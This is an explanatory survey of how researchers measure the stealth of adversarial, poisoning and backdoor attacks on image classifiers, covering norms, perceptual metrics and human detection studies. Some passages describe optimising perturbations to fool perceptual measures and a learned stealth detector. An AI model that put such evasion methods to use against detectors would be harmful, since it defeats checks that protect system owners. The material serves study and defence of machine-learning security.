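# How the Stealth of Adversarial Attacks Is Measured: Perceptibility, Detectability and Control of Attack Strength

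## What does it mean for an adversarial attack to be stealthy?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine-learning system's inputs or training data, meant to make the system err. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on programs that classify images, transcribe speech, filter spam and spot malware. Most of the work concerns images, where an attacker can often mislead a program with a picture that looks normal to people. Attack papers usually claim or implicitly assume that nobody would notice the change, but few include a test of this. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), who re-implemented 20 published attacks on image classifiers in *Hide and Seek*, knew of very few attack papers that used human judges or even reported a computed measure of how closely the altered images resembled the originals.

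### A small change with a large effect

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the standard illustration, in which an attack alters a photograph of a panda. The attack shifts the photograph's colour values up or down by .007 on the scale that the image classifier GoogLeNet uses internally, which is about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. People see the same panda, but the classifier's label changes from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%, according to the review *Adversarial Examples* (2018). The altered picture is an *adversarial example*, an input altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output, and the difference between it and the original is the *perturbation*.

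Goodfellow and colleagues shifted each colour value in the direction that they computed would raise the classifier's error. Random noise of the same size would have had little effect. The simplest case is a model that multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results. Shifting every value by $\epsilon$ in the unfavourable direction changes the total by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. This change grows with $n$, even though no single value shifts by more than $\epsilon$. A photograph at the size these classifiers use has more than a hundred thousand colour values, so shifts too small to see can add up to a large change in the output.

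A year earlier, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and shown how far a perturbation's effect on a model's accuracy can diverge from its visible effect on an image. On images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, adversarial perturbations with a typical size of about 0.06 made their classifiers wrong every time. Random noise with a typical size of 1 left the digits hardly readable to people, but a classifier still got 51% of them right.

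Szegedy and colleagues wrote the attack as a search for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. (They pushed a varied set of photographs to the label "ostrich".) Many later authors instead fix the largest permitted change beforehand and search inside that limit. Dai (2026), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks in Images*, sets out both versions. With a fixed limit, the task is in outline:

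$$\text{find } \delta \text{ such that } f(x+\delta)\neq y, \quad \text{subject to } d(x,\,x+\delta)\le \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $y$ its correct label, $f$ the model, $\delta$ the perturbation and $d$ a measure of the distance between two inputs; $x+\delta$ must also remain a valid image. The limit $\epsilon$ is the *perturbation budget*. For the panda it is .007, if $d$ is the largest change to any one colour value. The formula uses the budget as a proxy for a person or a detector, on the assumption that nobody will notice a change smaller than $\epsilon$. Much of the difficulty in measuring stealth comes from this substitution.

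### What the attacker alters, and who might look

The panda is an example of an *evasion attack*, in which the attacker alters an input to a trained model. A filter or a moderator may notice the change when the input is used, but sometimes nobody checks it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a commercial detector of phishing pages that sent uncertain cases to security analysts. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 of these cases. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimised perturbations.

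In a *poisoning attack*, the attacker alters the data that a model learns from. The natural observer is the dataset's owner or auditor, who has time to inspect the data and can see the labels as well as the images. An auditor who reads the labels will catch a stop sign marked "speed limit", however well the attacker has hidden the perturbation. Some attackers therefore leave the labels correct, which researchers call clean-label poisoning.

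A *backdoor attack* makes a model err whenever a chosen pattern, the *trigger*, appears in the input; on other inputs the model works more or less normally. Liu and colleagues give the example of a compromised model that reads a stop sign as "go straight" when the sign has a yellow sticker on it. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test data. A defender can therefore look for the altered training examples or for later inputs that contain the trigger, and can also inspect the model itself. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, class backdoors as a kind of poisoning. This is mostly right, but one of the attacks that Liu and colleagues tested inserts a small extra component into the network, so even a perfect audit of the training set would not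 reveal it.

### Counting successes and alarms

The *attack success rate* is the share of inputs that the model handles correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. The *true positive rate* is the share of attacked inputs that the observer flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of clean inputs that the observer flags.

For example, suppose a model classifies 900 out of 1,000 images correctly. An attacker alters those 900, and a detector then examines both the altered versions and their originals.

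| Images | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked, model now wrong | 450 | 270 | 720 |
| Attacked, model still right | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Clean | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The attack success rate is 720 out of 900, or 80%. The detector flags 540 of the 900 attacked images, a true positive rate of 60%, and 45 of the 900 clean ones, a false positive rate of 5%.

Papers differ in the denominator they use for the attack success rate. Dai divides by all test images, including those the model got wrong before the attack, so the same 720 successes out of 1,000 come to 72%. A true positive rate means little without the false positive rate, since a detector that flags everything catches every attack. Neither the success rate nor the true positive rate shows how many attacks both succeed and go undetected, which in the table is 270 out of 900, or 30%. Multiplying the 80% that succeed by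 the 40% that go unflagged would give 32% instead, because the detector in this example catches successful attacks slightly more often than failed ones. *Stealth Is a Relation, Not a Property* (Dipu, Miah and colleagues, 2026) reports this quantity separately, as the undetected attack success rate.

### Perceptibility, detectability and controllability

*Perceptibility* is how readily people notice that an input has been altered. It can be measured directly by showing people attacked and clean inputs and recording which ones they flag. *Detectability* is how well an automatic or statistical test can tell attacked inputs from clean ones. A program can use evidence that people do not have, such as how much the model's answer changes when the input is slightly coarsened, so a low score on one criterion does not imply a low score on the other. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) therefore measures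 the two separately for the same attacks, by training classifiers to pick out the attacked images and by asking people in a survey to rate how visible the changes were.

*Controllability* is how precisely an attacker can set the strength or form of an attack in advance. Observers don't perceive controllability itself, but it matters to stealth because stronger attacks tend to be more visible, so an attacker who controls the strength can choose the balance between a weak, hidden attack and a strong, visible one. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used collection of attack software, states that for the method behind the panda example, a larger $\epsilon$ makes misclassification more likely but also makes the change easier for a human to detect.

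*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) measures the human side of that trade-off for an attack on models that take in both images and text. Participants saw 50 pictures, half of them altered, and judged whether each had been altered. They flagged 42% of the altered pictures when the attack had a budget of 16, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 255, and 27.4% when the budget was 8. At the lower budget they also made more mistakes on the clean pictures, which suggests that they had become worse at telling the two kinds apart, not just more reluctant to call a picture altered.

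Attacks with the same budget can differ in how visible they are. The same researchers set four attacks to a budget of 16, showed participants 40 pictures, ten from each attack, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. Participants picked 84% of the pictures from one attack, 54% from another and only about 30% from each of the remaining two. Every picture was altered and everyone had to choose exactly half, so these percentages rank the attacks against each other but give little indication of how often a person would notice one unprompted. An attacker can therefore control the budget exactly and still have only loose control over what people see. Nor does drawing fewer flags than another attack prove that an attack is better hidden, because the researchers may have run it at a lower strength.

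### Stealthy to whom?

An *observer* is the person or program that might notice an attack, together with the information they have. That information matters as much as how well they can perceive. Liu and colleagues tested this with three groups of human observers. The first saw each altered image beside its original, as the owner of a dataset could. The second had a few clean images from the same dataset but not the originals, as an auditor might, and the third had nothing to compare with.

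One of the attacks was a backdoor whose trigger is an Instagram-style colour filter over the whole picture. Participants spotted the change 98.6% of the time when they could see the original, and between 33% and 39% of the time when they couldn't. The lower figures overstate what they noticed, because participants without originals also flagged untouched images, 12.5% of them when they had a few clean samples for reference and 23.7% when they had none. Liu and colleagues conclude that "stealthy" has two meanings here. Against the owner, who has the original, an attack needs *invisibility*, meaning that the altered image looks identical to the original. Against everyone else it needs only *visual benignness*, meaning that the image looks ordinary. A colour filter is far from invisible but often looks benign. Invisibility is not defined for some attacks, such as the adversarial examples Dai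 describes, which an image generator produces from scratch, so there is no original to compare them with.

Programs differ from one another in the same way. Dipu and colleagues altered recordings from event cameras, sensors that log each change in brightness with its exact time. They moved events slightly in time, which left one program's input unchanged because that program only counted events in fixed time windows. A program with shifted windows received different counts from the same recording.

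An attack that nobody could find in a single input may be detectable by statistical analysis of a long sequence. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) studies attacks on systems that act on a stream of observations. In its toy example, a system starts each round in one of two situations, with probabilities of one third and two thirds, and the attacker always shows it the wrong one. Each observation looks normal on its own, but over many rounds the situation that should be rarer appears twice as often as the other, so a simple tally exposes the attack. The paper also shows that some attacks within a small budget are detectable and some very large ones are not, so the size of the alteration is a poor guide to whether someone observing the whole sequence can detect the attack.

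An attack can be hidden from an auditor but obvious to an owner, and it can go unnoticed in each frame but be obvious in the totals across frames. Readers can therefore check a claim that an attack is "stealthy" only if it specifies who is observing and what they examine.

The literature has no agreed vocabulary for stealth. Szegedy and colleagues included imperceptibility in their description of an adversarial example. NIST's glossary leaves it out and defines an adversarial example as any modified test input that makes a model misbehave. *CatBack* (2025), which concerns backdoors in tabular data, uses "imperceptible" for what people or simple statistical checks would miss and "stealthy" for what gets past defences and closer inspection, so an attack can be both perceptible and highly stealthy. Dai uses "imperceptibility" for both, distinguishes human from machine imperceptibility, and calls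 its definition and evaluation "still an open question". Liu and colleagues use stealth to mean only stealth to human eyes. Even this narrower sense has no standard score. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine separate indices of image quality, on the grounds that such indices can give conflicting results for adversarial images and that attackers can optimise against them.

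## How is visible change in an image measured?

Setting a perturbation budget requires a rule that turns the difference between two images into a single number. Most attack papers use a norm, a simple formula applied directly to the stored colour values. Other measures approximate human vision more closely by comparing local patterns, perceived colours or the internal features a neural network computes from each image.

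### Norms, mean squared error and PSNR

A colour image is a list of $n$ values, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). If $\delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th value, the $L_p$ norm of the perturbation is

$$\|\delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

The higher $p$ is, the more the largest changes dominate the result. Four versions appear in attack papers:

- $L_0$ is the number of values that changed, regardless of how far. It is not strictly a norm, and some authors count pixels instead of values, as *Adversarial Examples* does.
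- $L_1=\sum|\delta_i|$ is the total amount of change.
- $L_2=\sqrt{\sum\delta_i^2}$ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images.
- $L_\infty=\max|\delta_i|$ is the largest change to any one value.

The panda's budget of .007 limits the $L_\infty$ norm. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) explains that this norm was chosen because digital devices round away changes below a certain size. The paper calls the choice "reasonable but arbitrary", because what people see also depends on how many pixels change. Some attacks limit two norms at once, as in *IWA* (2021), which combines $L_0$ with $L_1$ or $L_2$. Researchers still study norm-limited attacks, as in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026).

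Two other common measures are the $L_2$ norm in a different form. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared change, and peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts it on a logarithmic scale, in decibels:

$$\text{MSE}=\frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{n},\qquad \text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

A higher PSNR means a smaller change. For images of the same size, $L_2$, MSE and PSNR rank perturbations in the same order, so a paper that reports all three gives no more information than if it reported one.

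### Same $L_2$ norm, different picture

Suppose a 224 by 224 image is mid-grey throughout, with all $224\times224\times3=150{,}528$ values at 128. One altered version adds 8 to every value. Another adds 112 to the 768 values in a single 16 by 16 patch and leaves the rest alone. The patch contains 1/196 of the values, but each shifts 14 times as far, and $14^2=196$, so the squared changes add up to the same total:

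$$150{,}528\times 8^2 = 768\times 112^2 = 9{,}633{,}792$$

Dividing by 150,528 gives an MSE of 64 in both cases, and $10\log_{10}(65{,}025/64)\approx 30.1$.

| Measure | Every value shifted by 8 | One patch shifted by 112 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pixels changed | 100% | 0.5% |
| $L_0$ (values changed) | 150,528 | 768 |
| $L_1$ | 1,204,224 | 86,016 |
| $L_2$ | 3,104 | 3,104 |
| MSE | 64 | 64 |
| PSNR | 30.1 dB | 30.1 dB |
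| $L_\infty$ | 8 | 112 |

The first version is a slightly lighter grey, and someone who had never seen the original would have no reason to suspect it. The second has an obvious pale square. An $L_\infty$ budget of 8 allows only the first version, an $L_0$ budget of 1% of the values allows only the second, and an $L_2$ budget can't separate them.

Norms also don't measure how the changes are arranged. If the attacker adds 8 to a random half of the pixels and subtracts 8 from the others, every figure in the first column stays the same, but the picture looks grainy instead of smooth.

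### Measures that approximate vision

**SSIM.** The structural similarity index, which Wang, Bovik, Sheikh and Simoncelli published in 2004, compares small windows at matching positions in the two images. Let $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ be the average brightness in each window, $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ the standard deviations, and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance, which is high when the two windows get lighter and darker in the same places. The index multiplies three terms, for luminance, contrast and structure:

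$$l=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1},\quad c=\frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2},\quad s=\frac{\sigma_{xy}+C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_3}$$

The constants prevent division by numbers near zero. For pixel values from 0 to 255, the usual choices are $C_1\approx6.5$, $C_2\approx58.5$ and $C_3=C_2/2$. Identical windows score 1, and the image's score is the average over all windows.

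SSIM distinguishes the smooth shift from the grainy one. Adding 8 everywhere leaves contrast and structure at 1 and lowers luminance only to 0.998. For the random pattern, contrast times structure simplifies to $(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)/(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)$. On flat grey this is $58.5/(64+58.5)$, or about 0.48. On a busy texture with a standard deviation of 50, the same noise gives about 0.99. This matches human vision, since people find noise harder to spot in grass or fur than in a clear sky. But SSIM handles the pale square badly, because the square touches only about 1.5% of the usual 11-pixel-wide windows and the average stays above 0.98.

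**Colour distance.** Equal steps in red, green and blue values don't look equally large. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019), in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, demonstrate this with a bright green square. Random noise of up to 15 in the green channel is visible, but identical noise in the blue channel is not. They measure colour differences with CIEDE2000, a standard formula from the International Commission on Illumination. It describes each colour by lightness $L$, chroma $C$ (how vivid it is) and hue $H$, and combines the differences:

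$$\Delta E_{00}=\sqrt{\Big(\tfrac{\Delta L'}{k_LS_L}\Big)^2+\Big(\tfrac{\Delta C'}{k_CS_C}\Big)^2+\Big(\tfrac{\Delta H'}{k_HS_H}\Big)^2+R_T\,\tfrac{\Delta C'}{k_CS_C}\,\tfrac{\Delta H'}{k_HS_H}}$$

The weights $S$ and $R_T$ come from large experiments with human viewers, and the $k$ factors are usually 1. As a rule of thumb, *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) treats a distance below 1 as imperceptible, 1 to 2 as perceptible on close examination, and 2 to 10 as perceptible at a glance. The formula compares two colours at a time, so attack papers have to combine the distances over all pixels, for example by taking their $L_2$ norm.

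**LPIPS.** Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, which Zhang, Isola and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares what happens inside an image classifier when it processes each picture. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, describe the calculation:

1. Run both images through the same trained network. At each layer $l$, the network produces a grid of $w_l$ by $h_l$ positions, with a list of numbers at each position that represent features such as edges or textures.
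2. Rescale the list at each position to length 1, giving $\hat g_l(x)_{ij}$. This keeps the pattern of features and discards their overall strength.
3. Take the squared distance between the two images' lists at each position, average over the grid, add up the layers and take the square root:

$$d(x,x')=\sqrt{\sum_l\frac{1}{w_lh_l}\sum_{i,j}\big\|\hat g_l(x)_{ij}-\hat g_l(x')_{ij}\big\|_2^2}$$

The original version of LPIPS also weights the features to fit human similarity judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues leave the weights out because the measure tracks human judgement well without them. An LPIPS value depends on the network that computes it, so values from different networks are not comparable.

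All of these measures compare an image with its original, so they test invisibility rather than visual benignness. A colour filter therefore scores badly even if the result looks ordinary. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) does not need paired images because it compares the statistics of two collections, but it is imprecise for judging a single image.

### What norms miss, and why researchers keep them

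In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue that norms are an imperfect stand-in for human vision, because an altered image can look the same as the original when the norm of the change is large and look different when it is small. As an example of the first case, they cite slightly rotated and shifted photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. These look much like the originals, but at least 3,010 of their 3,072 values differ, and at least one value changes by 0.87 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

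They ran three experiments, with 399 participants in total, to challenge the second half. Participants chose a label for each image. Some saw untouched images, some saw adversarial examples meant to fool only a classifier, and some saw images changed by about the same amount to fool people as well.

| Size of change | Untouched | Altered to fool the classifier | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
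| $L_0$: 4–5% of pixels on average (digits) | 95% correct | 97% | 3% |
| $L_2$ = 6 (photographs) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| $L_\infty$ = 0.1 (photographs) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In the $L_0$ experiment, a member of the team edited the digits by hand, changing few pixels but making each digit look like another. The other two budgets are large. An $L_\infty$ of 0.1 is about 25 on the 0 to 255 scale, about three times the limit of 8 that Laidlaw and colleagues use for photographs of the same kind. Sharif and colleagues accept that people might be impossible to fool at lower limits, and they stress that the results don't show that published attacks are visible. But their test is lenient, because someone can notice heavy noise on a picture of a horse and still label it "horse".

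A change also has the same norm whether it falls on smooth sky or on foliage. Several attacks exploit this by placing the perturbation where people are less likely to see it. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) describes one that leaves smooth areas mostly intact.

Attacks with the same limit can also change an image by very different amounts. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, ran 23 attacks and a standard baseline on 5,000 photographs, all with an $L_\infty$ limit of 16 out of 255. Changing every value by the full 16 would give a PSNR of 24.05 dB. The CDA attack had a PSNR of 24.2 dB, so it changed almost every value by nearly the full 16, while the baseline's 28.1 dB corresponds to a typical change of about 10. The perceptual measures also ranked the attacks differently. The RFA attack had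 the best SSIM, because its changes follow the shapes already in the picture, but it had the second-lowest PSNR and the second-largest colour distance.

SSIM can also give low scores to images that look alike and high scores to images that look different. Sharif and colleagues found a score of only 0.36 between a picture of a horse and a slightly rotated and shifted copy. When they swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig in a picture, the result scored 0.95 against the original, higher than the 0.87 for a noisy copy with the original faces.

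Researchers still use norms despite these objections, mainly because they are easy to use. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, calls them "convenient to implement and to study mathematically", while noting that some work better than others. On handwritten digits, he found that $L_0$, $L_1$ and $L_2$ can put two different digits closer together than a digit and a noisy copy of itself. $L_\infty$ avoids this mistake because two different digits nearly always have a pixel that is black in one and white in the other. Norms also make results comparable, since two teams that use the same images and an $L_\infty$ limit of 8 allow the same set of altered pictures.

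The strongest reason to keep norms is that they allow proofs. In the linear model from the previous section, no perturbation with an $L_\infty$ norm of $\epsilon$ or less can change the total by more than $\epsilon mn$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. If the total is further than $\epsilon mn$ from the point where the decision flips, no attack within the budget can succeed, including attacks not yet invented. Neural networks need more elaborate arguments, but researchers have proved similar guarantees for them, such as the $L_2$ guarantees of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019). Nobody can write a similar bound for the set of changes a person would fail to notice, because that set has no formula.

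But the protection may not extend beyond the chosen norm. Laidlaw and colleagues tested a classifier trained to resist $L_\infty$ attacks. It classified 55.7% of images correctly under those attacks, but only 4.6% when the attack slightly warped the image instead.

### Attacks that optimise a perceptual measure

An attacker can also replace the norm with one of the perceptual measures. Zhao, Liu and Larson used CIEDE2000, searching for the smallest total colour distance that would still produce a chosen wrong label. They compared this attack with one that minimises $L_\infty$ and one that minimises $L_2$ on 1,000 photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, and all three succeeded on every photograph.

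| What the attack minimises | $L_\infty$ (0–255 scale) | $L_2$ (0–1 scale) | Total colour distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ | **1.59** | 2.51 | 318 |
| $L_2$ | 7.62 | **0.82** | 112 |
| Colour distance | 17.04 | 1.13 | **57** |

The colour attack makes larger changes by either norm but halves the colour distance. How much this matters to a viewer is less clear. Dividing the totals by 299, the square root of the number of pixels, gives a typical distance per pixel of about 0.19 for the colour attack and 0.37 for the $L_2$ attack. Both are well below the rule-of-thumb threshold of 1, although a few pixels could still be conspicuous. Zhao, Liu and Larson expect little difference when perturbations are small. They see more benefit when the attacker wants the classifier to be very confident in the wrong label, which takes larger changes. The typical distances are then about 0.39 for the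 colour attack and 0.80 for the $L_2$ attack. They support their claim that the changes are harder to see with colour distances and some example pictures, but no test on human viewers. They also report that their method, like the conventional ones, does poorly in smooth areas of dull colour.

Laidlaw and colleagues set the budget in LPIPS instead. In one version of their attack, the network under attack also computes the distance, so the attacker has to change that network's output while keeping its internal features nearly the same. In the other, a separate network computes the distance. They then showed people the original and altered images for one second each, with a short blank in between, and asked whether the two were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths each, LPIPS distances from the AlexNet network correlated strongly with the share of pairs that people called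 different ($r=0.94$). This correlation is between averages over groups of images, so it doesn't show that LPIPS is as reliable for a single image. Because people had judged every attack, the team could also compare success rates at equal visibility, and the LPIPS attacks had the highest.

### Why an attack's own measure is weak evidence

In the table above, each attack scores best on the measure it minimised. This shows that the optimisation worked, but it is weak evidence of what people see. Any computable measure only approximates human vision, so some images look more different than their scores suggest. Ordinary photographs and random noise may rarely be among them, but an attack searches a huge number of possible changes for ones that fool the classifier and still score well. This search tends to find changes that the measure underestimates. A measure that matches people's judgements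 on other images can therefore fail on images optimised against it.

Sharif and colleagues' $L_\infty$ experiment shows that optimising a similarity measure does not guarantee that the changes will be hard to see. When making the adversarial examples meant to fool only the classifier, they raised SSIM after every step to make the changes less visible. People's accuracy on these images still fell from 91% to 79%.

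Another weakness of learned measures is that they are neural networks and so have adversarial examples of their own. In *Stealthiness Assessment of Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a network, A2SM, to predict how well hidden a perturbation is, using 60 people's ratings of 10,586 altered images. On images held out from training, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.978 with human ratings, compared with 0.885 for both PSNR and $L_2$ and 0.657 for $L_\infty$. Much of this advantage seems to come from training on the same kinds of attack as in the test images. When the researchers trained A2SM on ordinary image distortions instead, the correlation dropped to 0.875, slightly below PSNR's.

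They then attacked A2SM itself. They took images that already contained adversarial noise and added a second, very small perturbation designed to raise the score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose by between 0.09 and 0.20, depending on the strength of the first perturbation. A rise of 0.20 is enough to move an image from "annoying" to "slightly annoying" on their rating scale. The researchers judged that the images looked essentially unchanged, but they inferred this from the size of the second perturbation, not from new ratings.

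Liu, Zhou and colleagues conclude that attackers should build attacks with traditional measures such as norms and use a learned measure only to score the results. This keeps the score independent of the attack until someone optimises attacks against it. Sharif and colleagues had already recommended testing with human subjects as well as computed measures.

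## What do people notice when they are asked to look?

Image measures only estimate what people see, so some researchers ask people directly. The answers depend on the attack, but also on whether people can see the original for comparison, how ready they are to call a picture suspicious, and how carefully they look.

### Twenty attacks and three kinds of observer

Liu and colleagues compared ten evasion attacks and ten backdoor attacks, some in more than one version, for a total of 23. They ran every attack on six image collections. Five held small pictures of objects, traffic signs and digits, and the sixth was ImageNet, a standard collection of larger photographs. Where an evasion attack needed a budget, they set it to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale.

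The participants were senior and graduate computer science students at three institutions. They returned 1,526 questionnaires of 20 items each, with 30,369 judgements in total. Of the three groups described in the first section, one saw the originals and decided whether the two pictures in each pair looked identical. The other two groups judged single pictures as benign or suspicious.

| What participants could compare with | Altered pictures flagged | Clean pictures flagged |
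|---|---|---|
| The original | 75.9% | 5.23% |
| Three other clean pictures | 62.2% | 12.46% |
| Nothing | 67.9% | 23.70% |

In the first row, "flagged" means that participants called the two pictures different, and the clean items were pairs of identical pictures. The rates behind the averages varied widely across attack versions. With the original alongside, participants flagged 11 of the 23 versions more than 85% of the time. The median questionnaire took 91 seconds, or less than five seconds a pair, so a dataset owner who still has the originals could check a sample quickly.

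Liu and colleagues first tried to recruit participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. To check the quality of the answers, they put two pairs of identical pictures and two pairs of completely different pictures into each of 200 questionnaires. Workers called both kinds of pair "different" about half the time, as random clicking would produce, so the team stopped using the platform. Careless participants are a particular problem in this field because they make attacks look stealthy. Someone who clicks at random flags altered and clean pictures equally often, just as a careful observer would if the attack were perfectly hidden.

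### Noise, patches and filters

The attacks either spread faint noise over the whole picture, place a small conspicuous patch on it, or transform the whole picture, for example by recolouring or warping it.

Patches were the easiest to spot. Participants flagged them 92.7% of the time when they saw the original alongside and 89.0% when they had only clean samples for comparison. A black-and-white square in the corner of a photograph looks out of place even to a viewer who hasn't seen the original. All the patches belonged to backdoor attacks, in which a model has to learn the patch as a trigger. Liu and colleagues argue that this requires a pattern strong enough to stand out.

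The evasion attacks that use noise were harder to see. Participants flagged 62.0% of these pictures when shown the original and 49.4% when shown clean samples. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest $L_2$ change that works instead of using up a fixed budget, was the hardest to see. Participants flagged it only 23.3% of the time, even beside the original. They flagged 70% to 80% of the pictures from backdoor attacks that use noise, probably again because the model has to learn the noise as a reliable signal, so the attacker makes it stronger.

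Seeing the original helped participants most with changes to the whole picture. They flagged 72.9% of these with the original and about half without it. The Instagram filter described in the first section is the extreme case. Many ordinary photographs are slightly yellow or faded, so a viewer has to know a scene's original colours to notice that they have shifted.

### Do people do better with nothing to compare?

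Participants flagged more altered pictures when they had no reference (67.9%) than when they had three clean samples (62.2%). Liu and colleagues had expected observers without a reference to do worst. Based on their results, they reject the claim that people who don't know the dataset are likely to miss adversarial examples.

But these observers also flagged nearly twice as many clean pictures. A higher detection rate can come from seeing better or from raising the alarm more freely, and the raw rate can't separate the two. Psychologists separate them with the sensitivity index, $d'$ (pronounced "d-prime"):

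$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the true positive rate and $F$ is the false positive rate. The function $z$ gives the point on the bell curve that has a given share of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)\approx 1$.

The formula assumes that every picture looks suspicious to the observer to some degree. This degree varies from picture to picture along a bell curve, and altering the pictures moves the whole curve up by $d'$ standard deviations. The observer flags every picture above some cut-off. Lowering the cut-off raises both $H$ and $F$ but leaves $d'$ unchanged. An observer who can't tell altered from clean pictures has a $d'$ of 0, however many they flag.

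Putting the average rates into the formula gives:

| What participants could compare with | $z(H)$ | $z(F)$ | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 0.70 | −1.62 | 2.3 |
| Three other clean pictures | 0.31 | −1.15 | 1.5 |
| Nothing | 0.46 | −0.72 | 1.2 |

By this measure, observers without a reference were the worst at telling altered pictures from clean ones, although they flagged more of both. If they had flagged only 12.46% of clean pictures, as the group with samples did, the model predicts that they would have caught about 51% of the altered ones instead of 67.9%.

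Suppose that 100 pictures in a dataset of 10,000 are altered. At the rates above, an auditor with clean samples for comparison would catch about 62 of them and raise about 1,230 false alarms. An auditor without clean samples would catch about 68 but raise about 2,350 false alarms, which means more than 1,100 extra pictures to check.

WaNet, a backdoor attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the picture, shows the effect clearly. Participants flagged the warped pictures 17.8% of the time with clean samples and 32.6% of the time without. Nearly all of this rise came from a greater readiness to flag pictures. At the average false positive rates, $d'$ is about 0.2 with samples and 0.3 without, so participants could hardly tell the warped pictures from clean ones in either condition.

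These calculations use rates averaged over many attacks, collections and people, which limits what can be concluded from them. A $d'$ computed from averages is not the average of the individual $d'$ values, because $z$ is nonlinear. False alarms also varied greatly between collections. On MNIST-M, which sets handwritten digits against patches of colour photographs, participants flagged 30.3% of clean pictures when shown samples and 48.8% when not. On ImageNet they flagged less than 5.5% in every condition. The loss of discrimination may therefore be concentrated in small, odd-looking pictures, where viewers can learn what is normal from a few samples.

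The 2.3 in the first row is also not strictly comparable with the other two values, because deciding whether two pictures are identical is a different task from judging one picture and needs a different model. Comparing the two groups that did not see the originals is safer, since both answered the same question. Calculating $d'$ separately for each collection or each participant would give a more reliable result.

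### What image measures predict

Liu and colleagues also scored every attack with 24 measures of image similarity or quality and compared the scores with the detection rates. The table gives rank correlations for two of the measures from the previous section. The correlations for PSNR are negative because a higher PSNR means a smaller change.

| Attacks and comparison | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
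| All attacks, with the original | −0.82 | 0.78 |
| All attacks, with clean samples | −0.59 | 0.64 |
| All attacks, nothing to compare | −0.48 | 0.59 |
| Noise attacks only, with clean samples | −0.80 | 0.81 |
| Noise attacks only, nothing to compare | −0.75 | 0.75 |

In the first three rows, the link weakens as participants lose access to the original. This makes sense because both measures are based on how close a picture is to the original, while people who can't see the original can only judge whether the picture looks ordinary.

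The last two rows show that most of the link remains when only noise attacks are compared. Adding noise takes a picture further from its original and also makes it look less natural, so the two questions have similar answers. PSNR is therefore reasonable for ranking noise attacks against each other, but poor for comparing noise with a filter or a patch.

The number of changed pixels, $L_0$, is misleading across types of attack. Over all attacks it had a weak negative correlation with detection, between −0.16 and −0.35, because patches change few pixels and are the easiest to see. Liu and colleagues list a small altered region among the things that help an attack escape notice, but their data support this only among noise attacks, where the correlation was 0.74 with clean samples. $L_\infty$ correlated with detection at 0.68 over all attacks with the original alongside, but at only about 0.05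 among noise attacks with clean samples. Many of the noise attacks had the same $L_\infty$ budget, so it could hardly distinguish them.

### Busy pictures hide more

The same attack was easier to see on some pictures than on others. Noise was harder to notice on ImageNet photographs, which are full of detail, than on synthetic digits with plain backgrounds, where participants flagged most attacks at high rates. Liu and colleagues conclude that complex content hides an attack, while noise is very noticeable on a clear sky or a white wall. The image measures did not reflect this difference, since each attack scored much the same on all six collections.

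The collections differ in picture size as well as content, though. For the questionnaire, the team enlarged the small pictures to four times their original size, which made each altered pixel bigger, and slightly shrank the ImageNet photographs, which may have smoothed away some noise. Size clearly matters for patches. Participants found squares of 4 by 4 pixels harder to spot on ImageNet, where they cover only 0.03% of a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, than on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, where they cover 1.6%. A cleaner test of content would add equal noise to the smooth and the detailed parts of the same photograph.

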